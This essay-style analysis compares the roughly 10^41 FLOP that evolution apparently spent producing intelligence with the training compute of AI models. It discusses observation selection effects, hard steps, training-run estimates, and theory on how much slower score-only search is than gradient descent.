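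The argument about DNA is reasonable, but 10^60 doesn't measure anything that evolution used. At 300 kelvin, the sunlight that reaches Earth in a billion years would supply enough energy to erase about 10^54 bits. An ordinary computer would therefore need at least a million times more energy to simulate this history than Earth received while it happened. Simulating every atom takes so much energy because a computer has to calculate interactions that happen in nature without any calculation.

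Shulman and Bostrom had replied to the general objection years earlier. AI programs often develop in very abstract environments, such as simple games or worlds made of mathematical symbols. They thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one that most closely copies nature. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly and present tests that gradually get harder. Natural conditions often hinder the evolution of intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and the ability to learn has little time to be useful where most animals die young. Shulman and Bostrom also considered letting simulated brains control robots in the real world, which would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment. But robots have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions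 of years.

No one has evolved general intelligence in an abstract world, so the reply is a plausible guess. Cotra expected the model to need more computation than its environment, and noted that agents that play video games use about as much computation as the games. If that ratio held, counting the environment would roughly double the estimate. Sempere quotes another forecaster, Misha Yagudin, who thought that leaving out the environment would be harmless if it added 10%, a mistake if it added a factor of ten, and a disaster if it added a factor of 10^10. The evidence doesn't exclude any of these, but it suggests that the factor would reach 10^10 only if intelligence needs a world almost as detailed as the physical one.

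### Luck and observation selection

Even a perfect copy of Earth might not produce intelligence a second time. If only one in a million planets with life produces intelligence, then 10^41 FLOP is the compute used in one lucky run, and someone repeating the process should expect to need more.

Because of the observation selection effect, the evolution of intelligence on Earth is only weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* illustrates the effect by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live in a world without it, so its existence is evidence that it is not that hard. But people could only find themselves in a world with intelligence, however hard it is to evolve. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences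 that might have led to an intelligent species, including a stabilising moon and an unlikely chemical accident that produced cells.

Shulman and Bostrom described two extremes. If intelligence is "non-hard", there are many simple algorithms for it, evolution can reach them through a smooth series of small improvements, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. If it is "hard", workable algorithms are rare and intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

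Whether people's own existence should still count as evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on a disputed question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated it with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that their room number is between 1 and 10, and the question is how likely they should think it is that the coin landed heads.

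Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers who actually exist. Heads and tails are equally likely before they learn their room number. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so learning that the number is low raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. On this view, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that the room number is low cancels this advantage and makes heads and tails equally likely.

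Under the self-sampling assumption, the existence of humans tells us nothing about how easily intelligence evolves if we compare humans with other evolved civilisations, because all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours easy intelligence, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains about 10^1000 times as many observers. Humans' late arrival in Earth's history and the absence of visible aliens are evidence against the easiest evolution imaginable, but the self-indication assumption still allows only a moderate amount of luck.

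The self-indication assumption's strong support for easy intelligence is also a weakness. Someone who accepts the assumption should go on believing in easy intelligence even if all the biological evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable. They should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided they initially gave that any chance. Readers who find these conclusions hard to accept need evidence from biology.

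### What octopuses and crows can rule out

Human observers would find intelligence in their own lineage whether or not it evolves easily. They would not necessarily find it in other lineages, so its separate origins there are evidence about how easily it evolves, even under the self-sampling assumption.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The crow's line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. If evolving such abilities from the first nervous systems had required an extraordinary accident, it would be very surprising for several lines to have evolved them.

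The intelligence of octopuses and crows doesn't rule out luck before their common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons themselves could be a lucky accident. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous trait that later made large brains possible. Eyes are a precedent, because the very different eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all depend on proteins and genes present in a shared ancestor. Luck may also have been needed to get from the level of octopuses and crows to ours. Their brains might work on principles that don't extend to human abilities, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to general thinking. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't prove that reaching human-level intelligence from there is hard, since the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

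Timing gives some evidence about that last stretch. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which will be habitable for perhaps five and a half billion in total. He saw no reason why the typical time for evolving intelligence should match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared early, so Carter concluded that it is much longer and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

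Later work by the economist Robin Hanson limits how many "hard steps" this could involve, where a hard step is one that would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The reasoning can be illustrated with burglars who each have an hour to open several locks by trial and error. If only the successful burglars report their times, the reported times will be similar for a lock that normally takes a hundred hours and one that normally takes a million years, because both had to open within the hour. On average, the time left at the end will be about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next.

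By the same reasoning, if a planet completes n hard steps within its habitable period, the chance that it does so within the first fraction f of that period is f^n. Earth took about four fifths of its habitable period, so the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven hard steps and about 1% with twenty. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests that hard steps come hundreds of millions of years apart.

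Humans separated from chimpanzees only about six million years ago. Erdil argued that if this period had contained a hard step, the whole history of life should contain about a hundred. By the formula, the chance of finishing a hundred hard steps as early as Earth did is about one in five billion, so he concluded that the final stage from apes to humans was probably not hard.

The model has critics on both sides. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a lucky step could go unnoticed within gradual change. An easily evolved part of the brain improves for a long time alongside a crude mechanism, then a much better mechanism appears by chance and replaces the crude one, and ordinary selection continues from there. By contrast, Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, discusses recent research suggesting that Carter's steps may not be so improbable.

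### The size of the correction for luck

The obvious correction is to divide the compute for one run of evolution by the chance that the run succeeds. Erdil used a model of Hanson's in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Simulating 10^20 planets at 10^41 FLOP each would take 10^61 FLOP.

One long run uses computation better than many short ones. The chance of completing n hard steps in a given time grows as the nth power of the time, as long as the chance is small. With six steps, doubling the number of simulated planets doubles the chance of success, while doubling the time multiplies it by 2^6, or 64. The lifetime of a sun doesn't limit how long a simulation can run. To make up for odds of one in 10^20, the run has to be longer by a factor of about 10^(20/n).

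| Hard steps | Longer run needed | Total from a base of 10^41 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 x 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 x 10^44 |
| 12 | 50 times | 5 x 10^42 |

Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction at no more than about six orders of magnitude, close to the result for three steps. The odds stay fixed at one in 10^20 in this calculation, so more hard steps mean a smaller correction. Both the odds and the number of steps come from a model of alien civilisations, which nobody has observed, so the limit of six orders is far less certain than the energy ceiling.

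For AI, the correction could be even smaller. If evolution's luck was in producing life or complex cells, engineers don't need to repeat it, because they start with computers. Erdil also pointed out that if everything essential to general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, that period is too short to contain a hard step, and no correction is necessary. One reader of his post asked whether evolution might instead have been unlucky, which would make 10^41 an overestimate of the computation usually needed. Erdil replied that the absence of visible aliens suggests evolution was lucky at some point, though possibly very early.

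If Earth was lucky after the first neurons appeared, natural selection would usually need more than 10^41 FLOP to produce a human brain. The raw gap of about fourteen orders of magnitude between evolution and Grok 4 would then understate how inefficient natural selection is as a search process. The gap itself would stay the same, because it is based on the computation evolution actually used on Earth.

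## The training compute of game-playing and language models

Counting the FLOP used to train an AI model takes no judgement about neurons. But most leading developers no longer disclose how large their models are or how long they trained them, so outsiders have to estimate the total.

### How to estimate a training run

One method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice (the utilisation), and by the running time in seconds. Rumour has it that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading language model of 2023, on 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a top speed of about 3 x 10^14 FLOP/s. If 22,500 of them ran for three months at 40% utilisation, the total is:

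22,500 chips x 3 x 10^14 FLOP/s x 0.4 x 7.8 x 10^6 seconds = 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI also gives 2.1 x 10^25 for GPT-4, from its hardware and training time, and labels the figure "low-precision".

The other method starts from the model and its data. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a simple network on one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass takes about four more, so training takes about 6 x parameters x tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Cotra gives its training data as 300 billion tokens:

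6 x 1.75 x 10^11 x 3 x 10^11 = 3 x 10^23 FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. The formula, which works for training on existing text, doesn't work here because making the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, is an extreme case. It learned by playing 29 million games against itself and ran its network about 1,600 times before each move. At about 200 moves a game, that makes 9 x 10^12 runs. Each run takes about 3.4 x 10^10 FLOP, judging by the network's size, so the games took about 3 x 10^23 FLOP. The gradient steps took less than 1% of that. Like natural selection, AlphaGo Zero used nearly all its computation to make attempts, although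 it learned from them by gradient descent.

### Models with undisclosed compute

When a developer doesn't publish a model's hardware or size, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the model's scores. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute figures one at a time and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the worst was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 x 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 x 10^24.

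Epoch AI doesn't use this method on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering, so a high score no longer indicates a large training run. Nearly all of the strongest models since late 2024 are reasoning models. Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that almost none of the leading models of the past year have even a crude estimate of their training compute, and that the estimates for other models can be off by up to a factor of 30.

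Three pieces of evidence bear on the models of 2026, and they don't fit together very well.

The best figure for a single model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a count from *The New York Times* of "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations. He adds that this is fifty million times the 1.8 x 10^19 of GPT-1, the first model in the series, which makes it about 9 x 10^26 FLOP. That is almost twice the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run.

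An outside estimate puts the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos 5 near 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP. It is based on a guess that Anthropic used 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% utilisation. It also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual 16-bit arithmetic but roughly doubles an H100's speed. The estimate would be about half as large with 16-bit arithmetic.

Anthropic's own statement suggests lower figures. In December 2026 the company's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which charts how well Anthropic's models predict text. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the release also says most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, who made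 the Mythos estimate, replied that "most" allows for exceptions, probably including Mythos and its sibling Fable. But he also reduced his guesses for some older Claude models, and he based his reasoning about Fable 5 on an assumed 3 x 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Mythos 5 could easily be several times too high.

Even a 30-fold error would change the raw gap between evolution's computation and the models' training compute by only about one and a half orders of magnitude.

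### The raw gap, model by model

The table uses Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution. The last column shows how long all the animals in her estimate together would need to perform as much computation as the training run.

| Model | Training FLOP | What it matched people at | Raw gap (orders of magnitude) | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3 x 10^23 | Go, beyond the best professionals | 17.5 | 0.03 seconds |
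| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | The video game StarCraft II, at the level of top players | 18 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 x 10^23 | Short news articles that readers could barely tell from human ones | 17.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 x 10^25 | Passing a simulated bar exam | 15.7 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 x 10^26 | Multiple-choice science questions written for PhD-level experts | 14.3 | 50 seconds |
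| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9 x 10^26 (newspaper figure) | See below for models of 2026 in general | 14 | 90 seconds |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3 x 10^27 (outside estimate, perhaps too high) | See below | 13.9 | 130 seconds |

Each game-playing program surpassed nearly everyone at one game and could do nothing else. Their training runs were among the largest at the time, but the growth in training compute since then has been in language models. Epoch AI searched for game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none.

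Language models of late 2026 can do expert work in several fields. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked without human help, studying security fixes that had not yet reached users to find the flaws they fixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%.

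GLM 5.3 is not the strongest model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. GPT-4 scores 126, Grok 4 scores 147, and Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, set a record of 174 in November. The scale has no human score, and the 27-point gap between Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 has no simple meaning, but the order of the models is informative.

### Seconds of evolution

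The animals in Cotra's estimate together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so dividing a model's training compute by 10^25 gives the equivalent time in seconds of evolution. AlphaStar's training is equivalent to a hundredth of a second, and Grok 4's to fifty seconds.

The nematode *C. elegans* takes about three days to grow from an egg to an egg-laying adult. In that time, the nematodes in Cotra's estimate perform 2.6 x 10^30 FLOP, five thousand times Grok 4's training compute. That training compute would therefore cover only about fifty seconds of their activity, which is too short for natural selection to favor one set of parents over another.

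Much of that contrast comes from counting every nematode species at once. A single average species performs at most 4 x 10^20 FLOP/s, so Grok 4's training compute would cover two weeks of its computation, or four or five generations. Selection achieves very little in five generations, but for all nematode species together, the same compute would cover only a tiny fraction of one generation.

### Hoogland's calculation

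In 2022 the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland used Cotra's figures to argue that evolution is 15 to 22 orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient descent. He compared GPT-3 with a bee because, by Cotra's estimates, both run at about 10^12 FLOP/s. He estimated that evolution used between 10^38 and 10^44 FLOP to produce social insects, which appeared about 150 million years ago, and that GPT-3's training used 10^23.5 FLOP.

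The subtraction is wrong at the upper end:

- 38 - 23.5 = 14.5
- 44 - 23.5 = 20.5

His inputs give a gap of 14.5 to 20.5 orders of magnitude. The low end rounds to his figure of 15, but his figure of 22 would require a total of 10^45.5 for evolution's computation. He also wrote that no objection could explain away a gap of more than 15 orders, but his lowest case, at 14.5, is below that threshold.

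Choosing a bee instead of a human also makes little difference to the total. By Cotra's dating, the first neurons evolved 600 million years ago, so three quarters of the history of nervous systems had passed before social insects appeared. At a constant 10^25 FLOP/s, the total up to that point is 1.4 x 10^41 FLOP, practically the same as her total for humans. The middle of Hoogland's range is therefore the usual raw gap for GPT-3, about 17.5 orders of magnitude.

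A more serious problem is that Hoogland matched the bee and GPT-3 by how fast they compute, not by what they can do. GPT-3 can write a paragraph, but it can't fly, find flowers or return to a hive as a bee does. Hoogland accepted that readers might find bees much more impressive than GPT-3, but thought the gap in compute was too large for this to matter. He may be right, but his calculation doesn't support this, because it doesn't estimate how much compute gradient descent would need to match a bee's abilities.

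### Compute outside the final run

The table covers only final training runs, while evolution's total includes its failures. A fair comparison would add the compute used for trial runs, for generating artificial training data and for models that developers never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the size of this omission for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took the research spending from IPO filings and converted the estimated FLOP of each released model into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilisation. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

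If xAI's spending resembled OpenAI's, the full cost of Grok 4 would be about ten times that of its final run, and the raw gap would fall from 14.3 to 13.3 orders of magnitude. The true correction is probably a little smaller, because these are shares of spending, and a dollar of research buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training. During research, chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers look for bugs.

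One year's spending also leaves out the earlier research that a model builds on, much of it by other companies. Counting that research could narrow the gap by one order of magnitude, or perhaps two, but not fourteen. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Running all of them at top speed for a year would give 2 x 10^28 FLOP, about forty times Grok 4's training compute. At that rate, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take more than four trillion years.

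### Growing budgets and cheaper capabilities

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. Each fivefold increase narrows the raw gap by 0.7 orders of magnitude. If this growth continued, the gap for the largest model would close in about twenty years, even if gradient descent never improved.

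Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, and spending on hardware for the largest run by a factor of about three. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of the increase, and better chips and longer runs account for the other 30%. The split is rough, since Epoch AI elsewhere attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs alone.

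GPT-5 did not follow the trend. Each of OpenAI's main GPT releases had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to keep this up. Instead, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scores 150 on the capability index and GPT-4.5 scores 138, so the more capable model has the larger raw gap between its training compute and evolution's computation.

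This can happen because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Better network designs, better data and better training recipes all contribute. An older forum post, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, uses a rate of 1.7 times a year for improvements in software. Epoch AI's capability scores and compute estimates suggest that progress has been faster than that, at least for language models:

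| Model | Released | Epoch AI capability score | Training FLOP | Raw gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 x 10^25 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125 | 1.0 x 10^24 | 17 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125 | 3.0 x 10^24 | 16.5 |

The three scores are equal within their margins of error. DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's level fourteen months later with a twentieth of the compute, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B did so with a seventh. These ratios imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of about fourteen a year in the first case and five in the second. Three models are too few to establish a rate, and GPT-4 probably used more compute than was necessary to reach its score in 2023. Later developers could also learn from what had already worked, and sometimes from text that earlier models had written, so some of the reduction depended on compute that another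 company had already used.

The same thing seems to have happened at a higher level of performance. Every Claude model in Epoch AI's list released between February and July 2026 scores at least 152, five points above Grok 4. If most of them used no more than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's statement implies, then some of them beat Grok 4 with at most a fifth of its training compute, about a year after its release. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but that figure doesn't cover training and includes the effect of cheaper chips.

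So the raw gap between evolution's computation and training compute is shrinking for the largest models and growing for any fixed capability. At GPT-4's level, it widened from 15.7 to about 17 orders of magnitude in little more than a year. The widening is better evidence about search efficiency than the shrinking, because it holds capability roughly constant on the AI side. But part of it comes from better data and network designs, which people supplied, so it can't all be attributed to gradient descent.

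## What theory says about selection and gradients as search methods

An animal's life produces one score for its whole genome, while a backward pass produces a slope for every parameter of a network. Mathematicians have worked out how much longer a search takes when it uses only scores. Their theorems cover problems far simpler than evolving a brain, but they give a rough idea of how much the lack of slopes could explain of the fourteen orders of magnitude between evolution's computation and AI training compute.

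### Why a gradient is cheap

Training calculates all these slopes using about three times the computation needed just to run the model. Measuring GPT-3's slopes by slightly changing one parameter at a time would take nearly sixty billion times as much computation as training uses to calculate them.

Gradients also take little computation for many functions other than neural networks. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, describes a general result from the early 1980s. If a program computes a function through an explicit series of differentiable operations, another program can compute the function's full gradient with at most four times as much computation, no matter how many variables the function has.

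This requires knowing the function's operations, which rules out old software that returns only an answer. It also requires storing every intermediate result, which can take too much memory. The function should also be smooth, because at sharp corners the only automatic technique Nesterov knew of multiplies the computation by roughly the number of variables.

Natural selection does not meet the first condition. An animal's genes affect how many offspring it has through its growth and its interactions with weather, food and predators, and no mechanism traces the outcome back through all of that to individual letters of DNA.

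### Searching with scores alone

Suppose a function has 1,000 parameters, each with an unknown target value, and the error is the sum of the squared distances from the targets. The slope for each parameter is twice its distance from its target. Moving every parameter against its slope, by half the slope's size, brings all 1,000 to their targets in one step. This takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the function.

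A gradient-free method can only choose parameter values and look at the resulting error. It might do one of the following:

- Raise each parameter by 1 in turn and record how the error changes. One evaluation at the start and one for each parameter are enough to calculate every target.
- Pick a random direction, measure the error at two new points along it, fit a parabola and jump to the lowest point. Among 1,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that leads to the targets, so the average jump removes only a thousandth of the remaining error.
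- Change all the parameters at random and keep the result only if the error falls. This is mutation and selection in its simplest form. Even when the changes always have the best possible size, nearly three in four make things worse, and the average trial removes 0.04% of the error.

The table shows how many evaluations each method needs to reduce the error to 1% of its starting value. The methods in the top two rows remove the error completely.

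| Method | 1,000 parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | equivalent of 3 | equivalent of 3 |
| One parameter at a time | 1,001 | 1,000,001 |
| Random directions | 9,200 | 9.2 million |
| Mutation and selection | 11,400 | 11.4 million |

This function is unusually easy because the error curves equally in every direction. In a general quadratic function, the curvature varies and the parameters interact. In *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) note that (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 scores identify all the coefficients of such a function with d parameters, which is 501,501 scores for 1,000 parameters. Each score supplies one equation, while each gradient supplies 1,000, so 1,001 gradients are enough to locate the minimum. Computing those gradients takes about as much computation as 3,000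 evaluations.

Dorn and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every gradient-free method. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed to get within ε of a quadratic function's minimum grows in proportion to d × √(LR²/ε), or to d² if that is smaller. Here d is the number of parameters, L is the largest curvature, and R is how far away the minimum may be. An accelerated form of gradient descent needs about √(LR²/ε) gradients, so a method that uses only scores needs about d times as many evaluations. The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of evaluations grows than for estimating the number itself. For 1,000 parameters, it guarantees only that a method needs at least 313 evaluations.

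Nesterov had shown that the penalty need not be much worse than this. On smooth convex functions, his random-direction method takes at most about d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. (A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from anywhere leads to the lowest point.) On functions with sharp corners, his guarantee weakens to a factor of d² when the method estimates slopes from scores at nearby points. He later published a version of this work with Vladimir Spokoiny.

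*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) settled a question about convex functions with sharp corners that had been open since 1996. At an accuracy where gradient methods need about d steps, any deterministic gradient-free method needs at least on the order of d²/log(d + 1) evaluations, even if every score is exact. The ratio is again close to d. An OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof, and Kerger checked it in the proof language Lean.

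### Noisy scores

In nature, scores also depend on luck. An animal with excellent genes can die in a flood. Something similar happens in training, where a model's error depends on which text it happens to receive. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how many steps different kinds of feedback require on convex functions when every step uses a fresh random sample:

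| Feedback at each step | Steps to get within ε of the minimum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1/ε² | none |
| Scores of two parameter settings on the same sample | d/ε² | d |
| A single score | d²/ε² | d² |

Scoring settings in pairs works better than scoring them singly because both settings in a pair face the same random noise, which cancels out of the difference between their scores. Littermates that grow up in the same season are a little like such a pair, though each also has some luck of its own. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) also gives d²/ε² for noisy single scores, on smooth functions that curve by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

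The d penalty for paired scores depends on gradients taking little compute. Duchi and colleagues point out that if each slope took as much compute as one evaluation, a full gradient would have no advantage. Backpropagation needs far less compute per slope, so the penalty matters in practice.

Noise also increases the number of evaluations needed for a precise answer. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) assumes fresh noise in every score and a minimum amount of curvature in every direction. Under these assumptions, cutting the error 100-fold takes 100 times as many steps with noisy gradients, but at least 10,000 times as many evaluations with noisy scores.

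They also designed an algorithm that only compares which of two settings is better. As the number of evaluations grows, its error falls as fast as that of any method that uses the noisy scores themselves, although it scales less well with the number of parameters. Selection also works by comparison, since what counts is whether an animal leaves more young than its rivals. Relying on comparisons seems to handicap selection less than luck and the lack of gradients do.

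### Applying the penalty to a genome

The human genome has about 3 x 10^9 pairs of DNA letters. There are four possible letters, so each pair holds two bits, and the genome holds 6 x 10^9 bits, or 7.5 x 10^8 bytes. If each byte counts as one parameter, the number of parameters, d, is 7.5 x 10^8, and a penalty of d is nearly nine orders of magnitude. Counting each pair as a parameter instead would add a little over half an order of magnitude.

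Nine orders of magnitude is a high figure for the penalty, because much of the genome does little or nothing. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) gives estimates of 200 to 800 million bits of useful information in the genome, or 25 to 100 million bytes. Using those estimates lowers the penalty to between 7.4 and 8 orders of magnitude.

The useful part may still contain far fewer dimensions than bytes. In the example, all 1,000 parameters affected the error equally. If only ten affected it, a random jump would remove a tenth of the error on average, and bringing it down to 1% would take about 90 evaluations instead of 9,200. The method wouldn't need to know which ten mattered. So the penalty depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which a change makes a real difference to the score.

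Dorn and colleagues' results also depend on the shape of the problem. If the sum of the parameters' absolute values is limited, only a few parameters can be large. The number of evaluations then grows with √d on smooth functions, and hardly grows with d on some functions with sharp corners.

Nobody has measured the effective dimension of a genome with respect to intelligence. If it were 10,000, the penalty would be four orders of magnitude. We can't tell from theory whether 10,000 is a better guess than 10^8, so experiments that run both methods on the same task are useful.

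Noise could instead raise the penalty. With single noisy scores, a penalty of d² for 7.5 x 10^8 parameters would be almost eighteen orders of magnitude, more than the raw gap for Grok 4. But this is a worst case, and mathematicians prove such bounds using functions constructed to be hard. On linear functions, which rise or fall at a constant rate, Duchi and colleagues report that a single noisy score is nearly as good as a pair, so the penalty falls back to about d. Nine orders of magnitude is therefore the maximum penalty only if noise doesn't add a second factor of d.

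Selection searched a compact genome, not the brain's individual synapses. DNA contains a recipe for growing a brain that then learns, and Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, notes that every organism in nature uses an indirect code of this kind. He cites early experiments with artificial neural networks in which indirect codes solved harder problems than codes that listed every detail, and solved them much faster. Applied to the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the formula would give a penalty of fourteen or fifteen orders of magnitude, which happens to match the raw gap. Searching the genome instead made the penalty five or six orders of magnitude smaller.

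Gradient descent usually searches the weights directly. Each gradient takes more computation in a bigger network, but having d weights doesn't also multiply the number of steps by d.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

Biologists have approached the same question by measuring how much information selection adds to the genome. In the simplest case, selection determines the letter at each of n places that would otherwise be random, and the genome gains 2n bits.

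J. B. S. Haldane showed that spreading a gene variant through a population takes a certain number of selective deaths, which are deaths that happen because an animal lacks the variant. Stronger selection spreads the variant in fewer generations but takes just as many deaths. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that the number of deaths corresponds exactly to the information gained, according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011). For example, taking a variant from one animal in 1,024 to every animal gains ten bits, because 1,024 is 2^10.

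A population can sustain only so many deaths per generation, which limits how fast selection can add information. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that the information expressed in some part of an organism typically grows by "a small fraction of a bit per generation". *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, gives a maximum of one bit per generation for a mammal species. Humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, or 300,000 generations at twenty years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 300,000 bits to the human line in that time, which is about 38 kilobytes, or roughly 6,000 words of plain text.

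Much of selection also only maintains the genome instead of improving it. According to the blog post, mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 10^8 each generation, which adds about thirty errors to a genome of 3 x 10^9 letters. Selection has to keep removing the harmful ones. A neural network's weights don't decay between training steps, so gradient descent doesn't have to repair them.

In a textbook chapter titled "Why have sex?", the physicist David MacKay (2002) reached a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a population that changes only through mutation gains about one bit per generation, while one whose members recombine their genes can gain up to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits, or about 77,000 bits per generation for the human genome. Recombination lets a descendant inherit useful mutations from different animals, whose lines would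 otherwise compete until one died out, so selection can act on many genes at once. But MacKay's figure assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently of the others, and real genes often interact.

Recombination may also help by increasing "mixability", the tendency of a gene variant to do well in many different combinations. Chastain mentions work on this role in *The multiplicative weight updates method for evolutionary biology*. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, agrees that sexual evolution can take in much more information than asexual evolution, but only if the genetic code spreads that information over many genes.

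A comparison of computation has to count animals, because each additional animal adds the computation of another nervous system. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves that the information gained in a generation is at most k × N × C. N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. The limit per animal is therefore k × C, so for the same variation in fitness, this kind of sexual reproduction only doubles it.

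So recombination can save many generations without raising the limit per animal by much. It helps a large population get closer to the limit, where an asexual one would waste most of its members. It can't remove the dimension penalty on the functions that Dorn and colleagues studied, because their theorem covers every method that uses only scores, including those that recombine candidates. Hledík and colleagues also found that selection gains the most information for a given variation in fitness when it acts weakly on many places in the genome.

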